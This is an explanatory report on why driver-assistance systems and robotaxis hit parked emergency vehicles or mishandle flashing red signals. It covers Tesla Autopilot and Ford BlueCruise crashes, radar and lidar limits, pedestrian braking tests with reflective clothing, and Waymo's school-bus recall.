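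All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways. Some of the struck vehicles were road maintenance trucks. NHTSA counted 15 injuries and one death. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds before impact, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 230 metres. In most of the crashes a forward collision warning went off just before impact, and automatic emergency braking came on in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the collision.

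NHTSA had detailed data for eleven of the cars. All eleven registered hands on the steering wheel, but none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all during the stretch of Autopilot use that led up to the crash. Most of the drivers evidently crashed while doing what Autopilot checked for.

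### Culver City, January 2018

A crash on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, at about 8:40 on a January morning is probably the best documented of the sixteen. *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) is the main account. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot order recalls.

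A fire crew had responded to a collision on the northbound side and parked their engine diagonally across the southbound carpool lane. A highway patrol car stood behind it on the left shoulder, and both vehicles had their emergency lights on. A 2014 Tesla Model S approached in the carpool lane with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver had set the cruise speed to 80 mph about five minutes earlier, but heavy traffic was holding the car to about 20 mph.

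| Time before impact | Speed of the Tesla | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 seconds | Rising from 9 to 18 mph | The Tesla followed a vehicle 9 to 14 metres ahead |
| 7 to 4 seconds | Steady at 21 mph | It followed a second vehicle, a large SUV or pickup, and the gap shrank from 45 to 33 metres |
| 4 to 3 seconds | About 21 mph | The SUV or pickup moved right to go around the fire engine |
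| 3 to 0 seconds | Rising from 21 to 31 mph | With no vehicle to follow, cruise control accelerated towards 80 mph |
| 0.49 seconds | About 30 mph | The system detected a stationary object and warned the driver |

When the warning came, the car was about 7 metres from the fire engine, too close for anyone to react in time. The preceding three seconds, in which the Tesla covered about 35 metres, were probably enough for an attentive driver to avoid the crash. If a driver had taken 1.5 seconds to brake while cruise control was still accelerating, then braked at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have stopped in about 25 metres. The Tesla's driver neither braked nor steered. He reported no injuries, and nobody was in the fire engine.

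The driver told investigators that he had seen the large vehicle change lanes but had not seen the fire engine. He had a coffee and a bagel with him, and he told a police officer that the radio had distracted him. NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019) includes a written statement, obtained by Tesla's staff, from a passenger in a neighbouring car. The passenger said the driver was looking at a phone or similar device in his left hand while his right hand touched the wheel. The driver denied using his phone. His phone records show no calls or texts in the minutes before the crash, but they can't rule out that he was using an app.

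Autopilot judged the driver's attention by torque, the twisting force his hands applied to the steering wheel. It was engaged for 29 minutes of the trip and detected his hands for 78 seconds of that, and not at all in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. It gave no alert in that time because, in slow traffic, the software allowed ten minutes without torque before the first warning. By 2019 Tesla had cut this to two minutes, which would probably have produced a warning before the crash, but the warning might not have made him look up for long. He said he had been touching the bottom of the wheel with his hand resting on his knee, which may have been too light a touch to register. The drivers in NHTSA's eleven cars passed the same kind of check and still didn't react to what was in front of them.

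The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, an Autopilot design that "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task", and use of the system that went against Tesla's warnings. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016, the agency had asked six carmakers to develop better ways of sensing whether a driver is engaged. Only Tesla had not replied by the time of the Culver City report. In a statement carried by Fortune (2019), the company responded that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance".

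### Why a parked fire engine is hard for driver assistance

For something straight ahead, the closing speed that a car's radar measures gives the object's own speed:

object's speed = car's speed − closing speed

If a car travelling at 30 metres per second closes on a truck at 5 metres per second, the truck is moving at 25. The car closes on a parked fire engine at 30, so the fire engine's calculated speed is zero, the same as that of a bridge, a sign or a metal plate in the road. A difference in height could distinguish the fire engine from the bridge, but at 100 metres a bridge 5 metres above the radar is only about 3 degrees higher, and older car radars measure vertical angles poorly or not at all. A car at 75 mph needs about 80 metres to stop even with hard braking, so the software has to decide whether to brake while the fire engine and the bridge still give similar echoes.

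According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, to keep it from braking for signs and overpasses. (NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the cut-off at 62 mph.) "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving. At these speeds, the system therefore still slows for a car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford, but ignores a fire engine that parked ten minutes earlier.

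Cameras can help identify the source of a radar echo, but a vehicle blocking the road is often parked at an angle rarely seen in normal traffic. Tesla told the NTSB that automatic braking on the Culver City car required the radar and the camera to agree, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent the system from classifying a vehicle as a threat. A fire engine parked diagonally could present such a shape. But the investigators did not have the camera's data, so they could not check whether the angle made a difference.

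Adaptive cruise control has a further difficulty when the car ahead moves out of the lane, which engineers call a cut-out. Until then, that car has blocked the view of the obstacle and kept the speed down. Once it leaves, the lane appears empty, and cruise control like the Culver City car's accelerates toward its set speed. To a human driver, a sudden lane change ahead is a clue that something is in the way, and the NTSB treats it as one in its analysis of the Ford crashes. The Tesla owner's manual warned that the system might not brake for stationary vehicles, "especially" above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way. The Culver City car never went above 31 mph in its last 15 seconds, so the weakness was not confined to high speeds.

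### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

The same failure occurred in two crashes in early 2024 that did not involve emergency vehicles. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, and hit a stationary car at night at more than 70 mph. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered away.

In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was lit and straight enough for the Ford's driver to have a view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. BlueCruise, which monitors the driver's eyes with a camera, had warned him 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash that he was looking away. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for about one second and spent most of the rest looking at the central screen, where he was following directions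 to a charging station.

In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stopped cars and killed both their drivers. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit, and concluded that she was probably using a phone. She held the phone roughly in line with the road, so the camera registered her as looking ahead.

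This Ford recorded more data than the one in San Antonio, including some output from its detection system. The combined radar and camera system first reported the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact. The camera alone had detected no threat. The system's confidence was too low to trigger automatic braking, but it requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in such conditions.

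The NTSB attributed both crashes to the drivers' failure to respond, and the San Antonio crash also to the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic braking while using BlueCruise, and for allowing cruise speeds up to 20 mph over the speed limit. Ford's eye-tracking camera measures attention more directly than Tesla's torque sensor, but a brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer.

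### Inattention, filtering or flashing lights

There are three main explanations for the Tesla crashes: drivers weren't paying attention, the software discounted stationary objects, or the flashing lights interfered with the object detector. More than one can apply to the same crash, since a Level 2 car hits something only when both the system and the driver fail to respond.

The evidence is strongest for inattention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. The agency set aside 489, usually because another driver was at fault, there was too little data or Autopilot was not fully engaged. That number also includes 75 crashes with the beta version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver assistance feature. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person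 or object in its path. These crashes caused 14 deaths and 49 injuries.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. The time was five seconds or more in 59 crashes, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in 8. In a group of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These figures overrepresent inattentive drivers, however often the software fails, because there is no crash to count when Autopilot misses a parked vehicle and the driver brakes in time. Reports about Ford vehicles show some of what crash counts leave out. NHTSA reviewed 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash and found a pattern of complaints that cruise control had failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, often forcing the driver to brake hard. The number of such near misses in Teslas would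 be a better measure of the software's performance than the crash counts are.

Radar filtering of stationary objects is well documented for Ford and plausible for older Teslas. The warning in Tesla's manual describes the symptoms, and the Culver City crash shows them, but no public document gives Tesla's rule for discounting stationary echoes. Radar filtering can't explain every case, because Tesla began leaving radar out of new cars in 2021 and NHTSA found the same crash pattern across all models and hardware versions. In one of NHTSA's examples, a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a 2023 Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across the road. A camera-only system can have a similar problem if it requires high confidence before braking for a stationary object. In about half of the sixteen original crashes, automatic braking came on before impact, so the software in those cars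 had detected an obstacle, but too late to avoid hitting it.

The evidence that the lights contributed is the weakest. Most of the early crashes happened after dark, the condition in which the PaniCar experiments found the largest swings in detector confidence, and the struck vehicles generally had warning lights on. But NHTSA was looking for crashes at emergency scenes, and it dropped the Laguna Beach crash partly because no lights were on, so most crashes on its list would involve flashing lights even if the lights did no harm. The Culver City crash happened in the morning, and the laboratory effect was much smaller in daylight. The two Fords hit ordinary cars with no emergency lights. In its two closing documents on Autopilot, NHTSA neither names the lights as a cause nor rules them out. The lights may have made some night-time crashes more likely, but stationary vehicles are clearly a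 problem even without them.

#### What remains unpublished

To test properly whether the detector's confidence fell in time with the flashing lights, an outsider would need the camera images from each crash and the detector's output for every frame. NHTSA reviewed onboard video and data logs for many of the crashes, but its published summaries contain counts and short descriptions. It has not said how many of the 211 frontal crashes involved emergency vehicles. An index of the case file from NHTSA (2024) lists an October 2022 memo about a request for confidentiality. Ford's file has similar gaps, because Ford marked the table of incidents as confidential when it amended its answers to the regulator.

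The crash rate is also uncertain. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives automatic crash data when an airbag or a similar device fires, which happens in about 18% of crashes reported to police. Tesla's published safety comparisons use the same trigger, so they leave out most minor crashes. Comparing carmakers by their number of reports is also misleading, because it exaggerates Tesla's share of crashes. Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 crash reports with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, largely because its cars send in data automatically. Ford filed 35. According to the NTSB, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks after it happened.

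### Tesla's emergency-light update

A few weeks after the investigation opened, Tesla changed its software so that a car using Autosteer at night would slow down and alert the driver when it detected emergency lights. NHTSA asked Tesla for information about these updates in October 2021, and its 2022 summary described them as "intended to improve the detection of emergency vehicle lights in low light conditions". Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published test results. The agency's list has one later crash, at Desert Center, California, in January 2022, but does not record whether that car had the new software.

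The update applied only at night, so it would not have helped in Culver City. A flashing light also shows only that an emergency vehicle is nearby, so the system must still determine whether the car needs to respond. The fire engine in Culver City was attending a collision on the other side of a concrete barrier. If the crew had parked on that side, a southbound car that slowed for any flashing light would have braked even though its lane was clear, with traffic close behind. The same could happen with a traffic stop on a parallel road. A system can avoid some of this unnecessary braking by estimating which lane the light is in, but that is difficult at long range, and waiting until the car is closer uses up the time gained by detecting the light early.

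There seems to be no public count of how often Teslas slow down unnecessarily for emergency lights. The nearest evidence is a separate investigation of unexpected braking in 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars with cruise control engaged. NHTSA received reports about 25,900 vehicles but no reports of crashes, and closed the case without requiring action. The reports cover unexpected slowing in general, so they can't show what share, if any, emergency lights caused, but they do show how much false braking drivers notice. Ford had false braking in mind when it programmed its cruise control to ignore stationary objects.

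### The 2023 recall and the query that followed

NHTSA began meeting with Tesla about its concerns in October 2023. On 12 December, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States with Autopilot. The agency closed its investigation, EA22-002, in April 2024. NHTSA concluded in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with "permissive operating capabilities", and that this had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. It called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering and switched Autosteer off if they persisted, while the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

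Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers unsure which features are on | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, and turns off cruise control as well if the driver overrides the steering |
| Use of Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
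| Drivers who look away as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring just after it is switched on |
| Drivers who repeatedly ignore the road | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Alerts that are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The recall addresses driver inattention, on the reasoning that a Level 2 system will always miss some things and needs a driver who is watching. None of its five parts changes how the car detects or brakes for a parked fire engine.

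On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, and none had reported injuries. These crashes, which occurred over about four months, don't show that the remedy failed, because nobody outside Tesla knew how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA asked for that mileage by week, with and without the remedy, but the answer does not appear to be public.

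NHTSA also objected to the design of the remedy. In tests with the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when attention warnings began. The single-pull setting was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could turn it on or off while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after releasing it. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain why it had released two other updates, aimed at crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, without making them part of the recall.

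By January 2026, Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The query into the remedy's effectiveness appears to still be open in late 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

That query does not cover Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA is investigating separately. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, the agency upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026 and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. Its concerns include how the system performs in poor visibility and whether it gives drivers enough warning.

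## Reflective markings, lidar and automatic braking

Road signs, traffic cones, fire engine stripes and safety vests carry retroreflective material so that they stand out in drivers' headlights. Lidar emits its own light, so these objects stand out to it too. *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2019) recommended lidar for finding street signs because they return much stronger echoes than their surroundings. A review of roadwork research, *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* (2021), reported that lidar was less sensitive than cameras to shadow, sunlight and darkness, although a sign's angle could affect its echo.

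On many newer lidars, however, a very strong echo can corrupt the measurements around it.

### Saturation, blooming and ghost objects

A matt surface scatters laser light in all directions, so very little of it reaches the lidar's lens. A retroreflector sends the light back in a narrow cone. If both surfaces reflect the same total amount of light, the retroreflector's echo is stronger by a factor of about

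1 / θ²

where θ is half the cone's angle, in radians. For a half-angle of 1 degree (0.017 radians), the factor is about 3,300. Real materials vary with grade, age and angle. In experiments by Gump, Henley and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosts in the Point Clouds*, a filter that cut the laser's output to one ten-thousandth made the overload from a stop sign negligible.

The overload occurs because many compact lidars use detectors that count single photons and switch off for several nanoseconds after each one. When a strong echo arrives, the first photons trigger the detector and it misses the later ones. This effect, called pileup, makes the echo seem weaker and earlier than it was, so the sign appears too close, by 15 centimetres for each nanosecond of error.

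Some of the returning light also bounces between the lens and the detectors and lands on the wrong ones, creating false points that engineers call blooming. This stray light is usually thousands of times fainter than the direct echo, if not more, but when the direct echo is 3,300 times stronger than normal, even a thousandth of it is stronger than the echo from a matt object. The stray light arrives at almost the same moment as the direct echo, so the lidar places the false points beside the sign, at the sign's distance.

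Blooming can therefore create false objects and hide real ones. Gump and colleagues give the examples of an overhead sign that produces a phantom wall across a freeway, making a vehicle brake, and a stop sign that hides a child beneath it. Their lidar reads six rows of detectors at a time, so its false points formed horizontal bands six rows high. A cone at the edge of an open lane could produce a similar band that extends into the lane.

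An object tracker may not remove such a phantom. ISO's draft standard *Road vehicles — Test method for automotive lidar* (2026) defines ghost points as false detections that are "temporally stable", and trackers are built to accept objects that persist from frame to frame.

Older spinning lidars largely avoided blooming. The Velodyne HDL-64E, for example, had two groups of 32 detectors with separate optics, and only one detector in each group was active at a time. Researchers recorded many widely used driving datasets with lidars of this kind, so the data contain little blooming. *VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose simulators usually leave it out too, and describes a simulator that reproduces both the blooming and the pileup of a real lidar. A developer who relied on public data and ordinary simulators could finish testing without encountering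 a bad case of blooming. Robotaxi companies also have their own recordings, which may contain many such cases.

In an outdoor comparison in Florida in April 2022, five of eight automotive lidars lost detection range when reflective signs, cones and barricades were placed beside the targets. The targets were child-sized grey boards that reflected 10% of the light, and engineers first tested the lidars on the boards alone. The largest loss was from 90 metres to 45, and another lidar's range fell from 40 metres to 25. A sixth lidar still detected the board at 120 metres but missed those at 80 and 100. At 45 mph, a car needs about 29 metres to stop with hard braking, so a drop from 40 metres to 25 could leave it too little room to stop.

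### What the corrections discard

The simplest correction is to delete the points around any very bright object. This removes the phantom wall, but it can also remove a person standing next to the sign. Software can instead be trained to recognize blooming. Gump and colleagues tried one such program, which its developers had trained on artificial images of simple shapes such as octagons and rectangles. It performed poorly on a cone and a safety vest.

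Their own method works on the raw echoes, before the lidar turns them into points. It first corrects for pileup to estimate how bright each strong echo really was. It then predicts how much stray light that echo sends to every other detector, using a map of the sensor's internal scattering that the team made with an infrared flashlight. Finally, it gives each echo a confidence value:

C = −ln P(Y) if Y ≥ G, and C = 0 if Y < G

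Y is the number of photons counted, G is the number expected from stray light alone, and P(Y) is the probability of counting exactly Y photons if stray light were the only source. If G is 20 photons over a large number of laser pulses, an echo of 18 photons scores 0, one of 22 scores about 2.6, and one of 60 scores about 29. The lidar keeps the highest-scoring echo in each direction.

In the laboratory, the method recovered a black mannequin standing at the same distance as a stop sign and a reflective traffic drum, a hard case because the real and false echoes overlap in time. The method can still lose a faint object if it overestimates the stray light. The team has not tested it in outdoor traffic, where sunlight adds noise. Dust or scratches on the lens could also make the scattering map inaccurate.

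Mirror-like surfaces produce another kind of ghost. A shop window can reflect the laser onto a parked car, and the lidar then registers a second car behind the glass. Software can remove the copy by comparing it with the original, but *Ghost-FWL* (2026) notes that this works best for a stationary lidar with a full 360-degree view. Automotive lidars typically cover 80 to 120 degrees and keep moving, so they seldom capture both the object and its reflection in one scan.

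The draft ISO test for blooming would make lidars easier to compare. It counts the false points just outside the edge of a reflective board at various distances. However, it does not check whether the lidar misses a dim object beside the board, which is the more dangerous result for a road worker standing next to a sign.

### Flashing lamps, smoke and spray

A fire engine's flashing LED lamps are unlikely to disturb lidar. They emit visible light, roughly 630 nanometres for red and 470 for blue, while automotive lidars use infrared lasers, commonly at 905, 940 or 1,550 nanometres. A narrow filter in front of the detectors blocks most other light. The draft ISO test for interference from lamps accordingly requires either sunlight or a source in the lidar's own infrared band. This conclusion is inferred from the wavelengths and not from a test with emergency lamps, and it applies less well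 to older halogen lamps, which emit a lot of infrared. On most modern fire engines, the reflective chevrons are more likely than the lamps to cause problems for lidar.

Smoke is a bigger problem, and burning flares and vehicle fires both produce it. Particles in the air weaken the laser pulse on the way out and again on the way back. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving data, models this loss for fog as

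received power ∝ exp(−2αR)

where R is the distance to the object and α is the fraction of light lost per metre, when that fraction is small. With α at 0.03, roughly a fog in which people can see 100 metres, an object 50 metres away returns 5% of its clear-air echo and one at 100 metres returns 0.25%.

The fog also returns its own echo, which can be stronger than the object's. Lidars typically report only the two or three strongest echoes for each beam, according to *Fog-FWL* (2026), so a weak echo from a real object may be discarded before any software can look for it. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) describes how dense smoke and rain similarly reduce the number of valid points and change their pattern in tunnels and other underground sites.

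Reflective markings probably help lidar in fog. An echo that starts 3,300 times stronger than normal is still strong after the fog has removed 95% of it, so a lidar may detect a worker's vest or a cone at a distance where it can no longer detect an unmarked person. Spray from tyres can also add false points. The draft ISO standard lists thrown-up water and dust among the causes of ghost points but leaves them out of its tests.

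Radar works much better in fog because its waves are about 4 millimetres long at the usual 77 gigahertz, at least 100 times the size of a fog droplet. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a review, calls the effect of fog and smoke on such radar negligible. It found that fog and smoke affect lidar most and also reduce the contrast of camera images.

### Reflective clothing and automatic emergency braking

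Reflective material can cause trouble for systems that don't use lidar. In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published a test of pedestrian automatic emergency braking in three production cars with human drivers. All three systems used cameras and two also had radar, but none used lidar, so the results are weak evidence about lidar-equipped robotaxis.

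Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at night. Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph while an adult mannequin crossed from either side. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends.

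Of the 167 runs, 55 used the Honda, 59 the Mazda and 53 the Subaru. The Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. The table gives the average reduction in speed with low beams. An average below 100% means at least one run ended in a collision.

| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
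| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

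The Mazda's results are the clearest evidence against the strips. It slowed for the mannequin in black under all three lighting levels, but never when the same black clothes had strips. The jacket helped the Mazda in the two darker conditions. The Honda did not brake for the mannequin in any clothing on the unlit crosswalk, so only its results with lighting show the harm from reflective material.

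Reflective strips at a person's joints move in a pattern that human drivers quickly recognise as walking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces rather than one human shape, but they say the cause is unclear. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, calling the result a "worrisome blind spot". The Honda had earned the second-highest grade, "advanced", in the institute's earlier night-time rating, which used a mannequin in a black shirt and blue trousers.

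Roadside workers usually wear reflective strips on bright orange or yellow clothing rather than black. The motoring organisation AAA tested that combination later in the year for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). A mannequin crossed an unlit track at night, first in ordinary clothes and then in a fluorescent shirt and trousers of the highest visibility class, with reflective bands. Four cars made five runs at 25 mph with each outfit.

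| Car | Collisions avoided, ordinary clothes | Collisions avoided, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The totals are nearly equal, at 12 and 13 out of 20, so high-visibility clothing does not confuse braking systems in general. The Accord's results are worrying, although a fall from two to none in five runs could be chance. The car gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five high-visibility runs, and another Honda had failed with reflective clothing in the IIHS test. In daylight, the Accord stopped for the same outfit every time.

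### Does adding lidar or radar solve the problem?

Extra sensors help most with obstacles that a camera misses. Lidar can still detect a parked fire engine when lens flare hides it from the camera, and radar can detect it through smoke, unless the software filters out stationary objects.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of parked fire engines and each falsely detect an obstacle in 1% of empty scenes. If their errors are independent and the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses 1% of the fire engines and brakes needlessly in about 2% of the empty scenes. If it brakes only when both detect one, needless braking falls to 0.01%, but the car misses 19% of the fire engines, nearly twice as many as with one sensor. The Tesla in Culver City was designed to brake automatically only if its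 radar and camera agreed.

The errors are also not fully independent. At night, a fire engine's lamps can cause flare in the camera while its chevrons cause blooming in the lidar, and smoke degrades both sensors. In the IIHS test, at least one of the two cars that did not respond to the reflective strips had radar as well as a camera.

Only cameras register lamps and colours, and lidar and radar do not help a vehicle work out what a row of cones or an officer's gesture means. Some of Waymo's robotaxis have driven into coned-off freeway lanes even though they carry all three types of sensor.

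Tesla is the best-known advocate of relying on cameras alone. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that cameras and a good enough neural network should suffice, because people drive with their eyes and a brain, and roads are designed for this. He also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because when lidar or radar data conflicts with the camera data, the software has to choose which data to use. Leaving out the extra sensors also makes each car cheaper.

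The point about disagreement is partly right. Lidar can falsely report a wall beside a reflective sign, which a camera-only car would not do, and a car that ignores such reports will sometimes overrule a lidar that is right. The Model 3's five successes in the AAA test also show that a car without radar or lidar can handle reflective clothing at night. But disagreement between sensors is also useful, because a car can slow down while it collects more data when only one of its sensors detects an obstacle. A camera-only car whose detector misses the obstacle has no other measurement to prompt it to slow down.

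Musk's comparison with human drivers is weaker for emergency scenes, where people rely on background knowledge as well as sight. An automated system needs that knowledge whether or not it has lidar. The case for lidar and radar is therefore much stronger for avoiding collisions with vehicles and people than for obeying the signals around them.

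## School buses and railway crossings: flashing red lights that mean stop

A flashing red light has more than one meaning on American roads. Above an ordinary junction it works like a stop sign, so drivers stop and then go when the way is clear. At a stopped school bus or a railway crossing with a train coming, drivers must stop and stay stopped. An automated vehicle must recognise the signal and keep obeying it, perhaps for a minute or more while nothing in front of it moves.

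Waymo's robotaxis have stopped for school buses and then driven on too early. Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a human driver must supervise, have driven toward or through active railway crossings. Waymo has explained its fault in some detail, but explanations of Tesla's are still largely guesswork.

### The bus in Atlanta

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out on the left and its crossing control arm, a bar that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper, out at the front. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the robotaxi stopped at first, then turned briefly right to avoid the corner of the bus, turned left across the front of it and drove the length of its left side. It passed both arms and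 drove close to students who were getting off.

A television station broadcast a video of the manoeuvre, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency had only that one report, but it thought similar incidents were very likely to have happened before because Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week.

### How the software overruled the stop arm

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's own account of the fault, which worked like this:

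1. The robotaxi stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the robotaxi was yielding, the software determined that it might be impeding the bus or another "priority vehicle".
3. The software gave clearing the way precedence over staying put.
4. The robotaxi drove on before the bus driver had switched off the lights or folded the arm back.

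Waymo had designed the system to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This is sensible on most streets, where a robotaxi should move if it is blocking a city bus that is trying to leave its stop. But a school bus with its stop arm out isn't trying to leave, so a car that waits for it isn't in its way.

The vehicle's initial stop is the main evidence that the cameras were not at fault, because a vehicle that had missed the bus or its signals would have had no reason to stop. In the terms used for the parked fire engine, the signal was outweighed.

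The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, triggered it by changing how the system predicted other road users' actions. After the change, the software sometimes classified the car as impeding a priority vehicle at a school bus stop.

Waymo has not published how its planner weighs these things, but an invented example shows how a change in prediction can expose an old fault in the priorities. Suppose the planner gives a penalty of 4 for passing a stopped school bus and a penalty of 10 for impeding a priority vehicle, and multiplies the second by p, the predicted probability that it really is impeding one. The robotaxi then drives on whenever

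10p > 4, or p > 0.4

A robotaxi that stayed beside a stopped school bus when its old software put p at 0.2 will go if new software puts p at 0.5, even though both penalties are the same.

The software therefore made two errors. It predicted wrongly, and it acted on that prediction because it ranked getting out of the way above remaining stationary for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo says the updated software no longer uses that ranking. Changing the ranking is a better fix than improving the predictions, because some predictions will always be wrong, and with the right ranking a wrong one does no harm here. The remedy also included other, unspecified changes to behaviour around school buses.

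Under ISO 21448 this would count as a specification insufficiency. The engineers who changed the prediction module had no obvious reason to think about stop arms, and a test of that module alone could have shown an improvement. Only a test of the whole system at a school bus stop would have revealed the problem, and the filing does not describe the testing done on the release.

Waymo found the fault fairly quickly. Its first known case was on 22 September, when a robotaxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove past the stop arm. (The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but NHTSA describes that robotaxi as stopping first, so these may be separate cases.) In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the behaviour. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and the company installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles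 between 5 and 17 November. The decision to call this a recall came on 2 December.

Waymo adds in the filing that no collisions occurred, and that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while the robotaxis drove past. That is a fair point about the severity of the fault, but only a partial defence, because the stop arm is there to protect children still hidden by the bus.

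### Three sets of counts

Waymo, Austin and Atlanta each counted something different, and the figures should not be added together.

| Who counted | Number | Period | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12 | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Citations that Waymo linked to the fault in its recall |
| Austin Independent School District | 19 | Start of the 2025–26 school year to November 2025 | Robotaxis that the district documented passing its buses |
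| Atlanta Public Schools | 6 | May to 11 November 2025 | Robotaxis that the district reported passing its buses |

NHTSA got Austin's figure from a letter the school district sent to Waymo. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the letter's description of one robotaxi that passed a bus "while the student was still in the road". The Atlanta figure comes from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The newspaper obtained video of all six incidents, and in at least three a robotaxi crossed a double yellow line.

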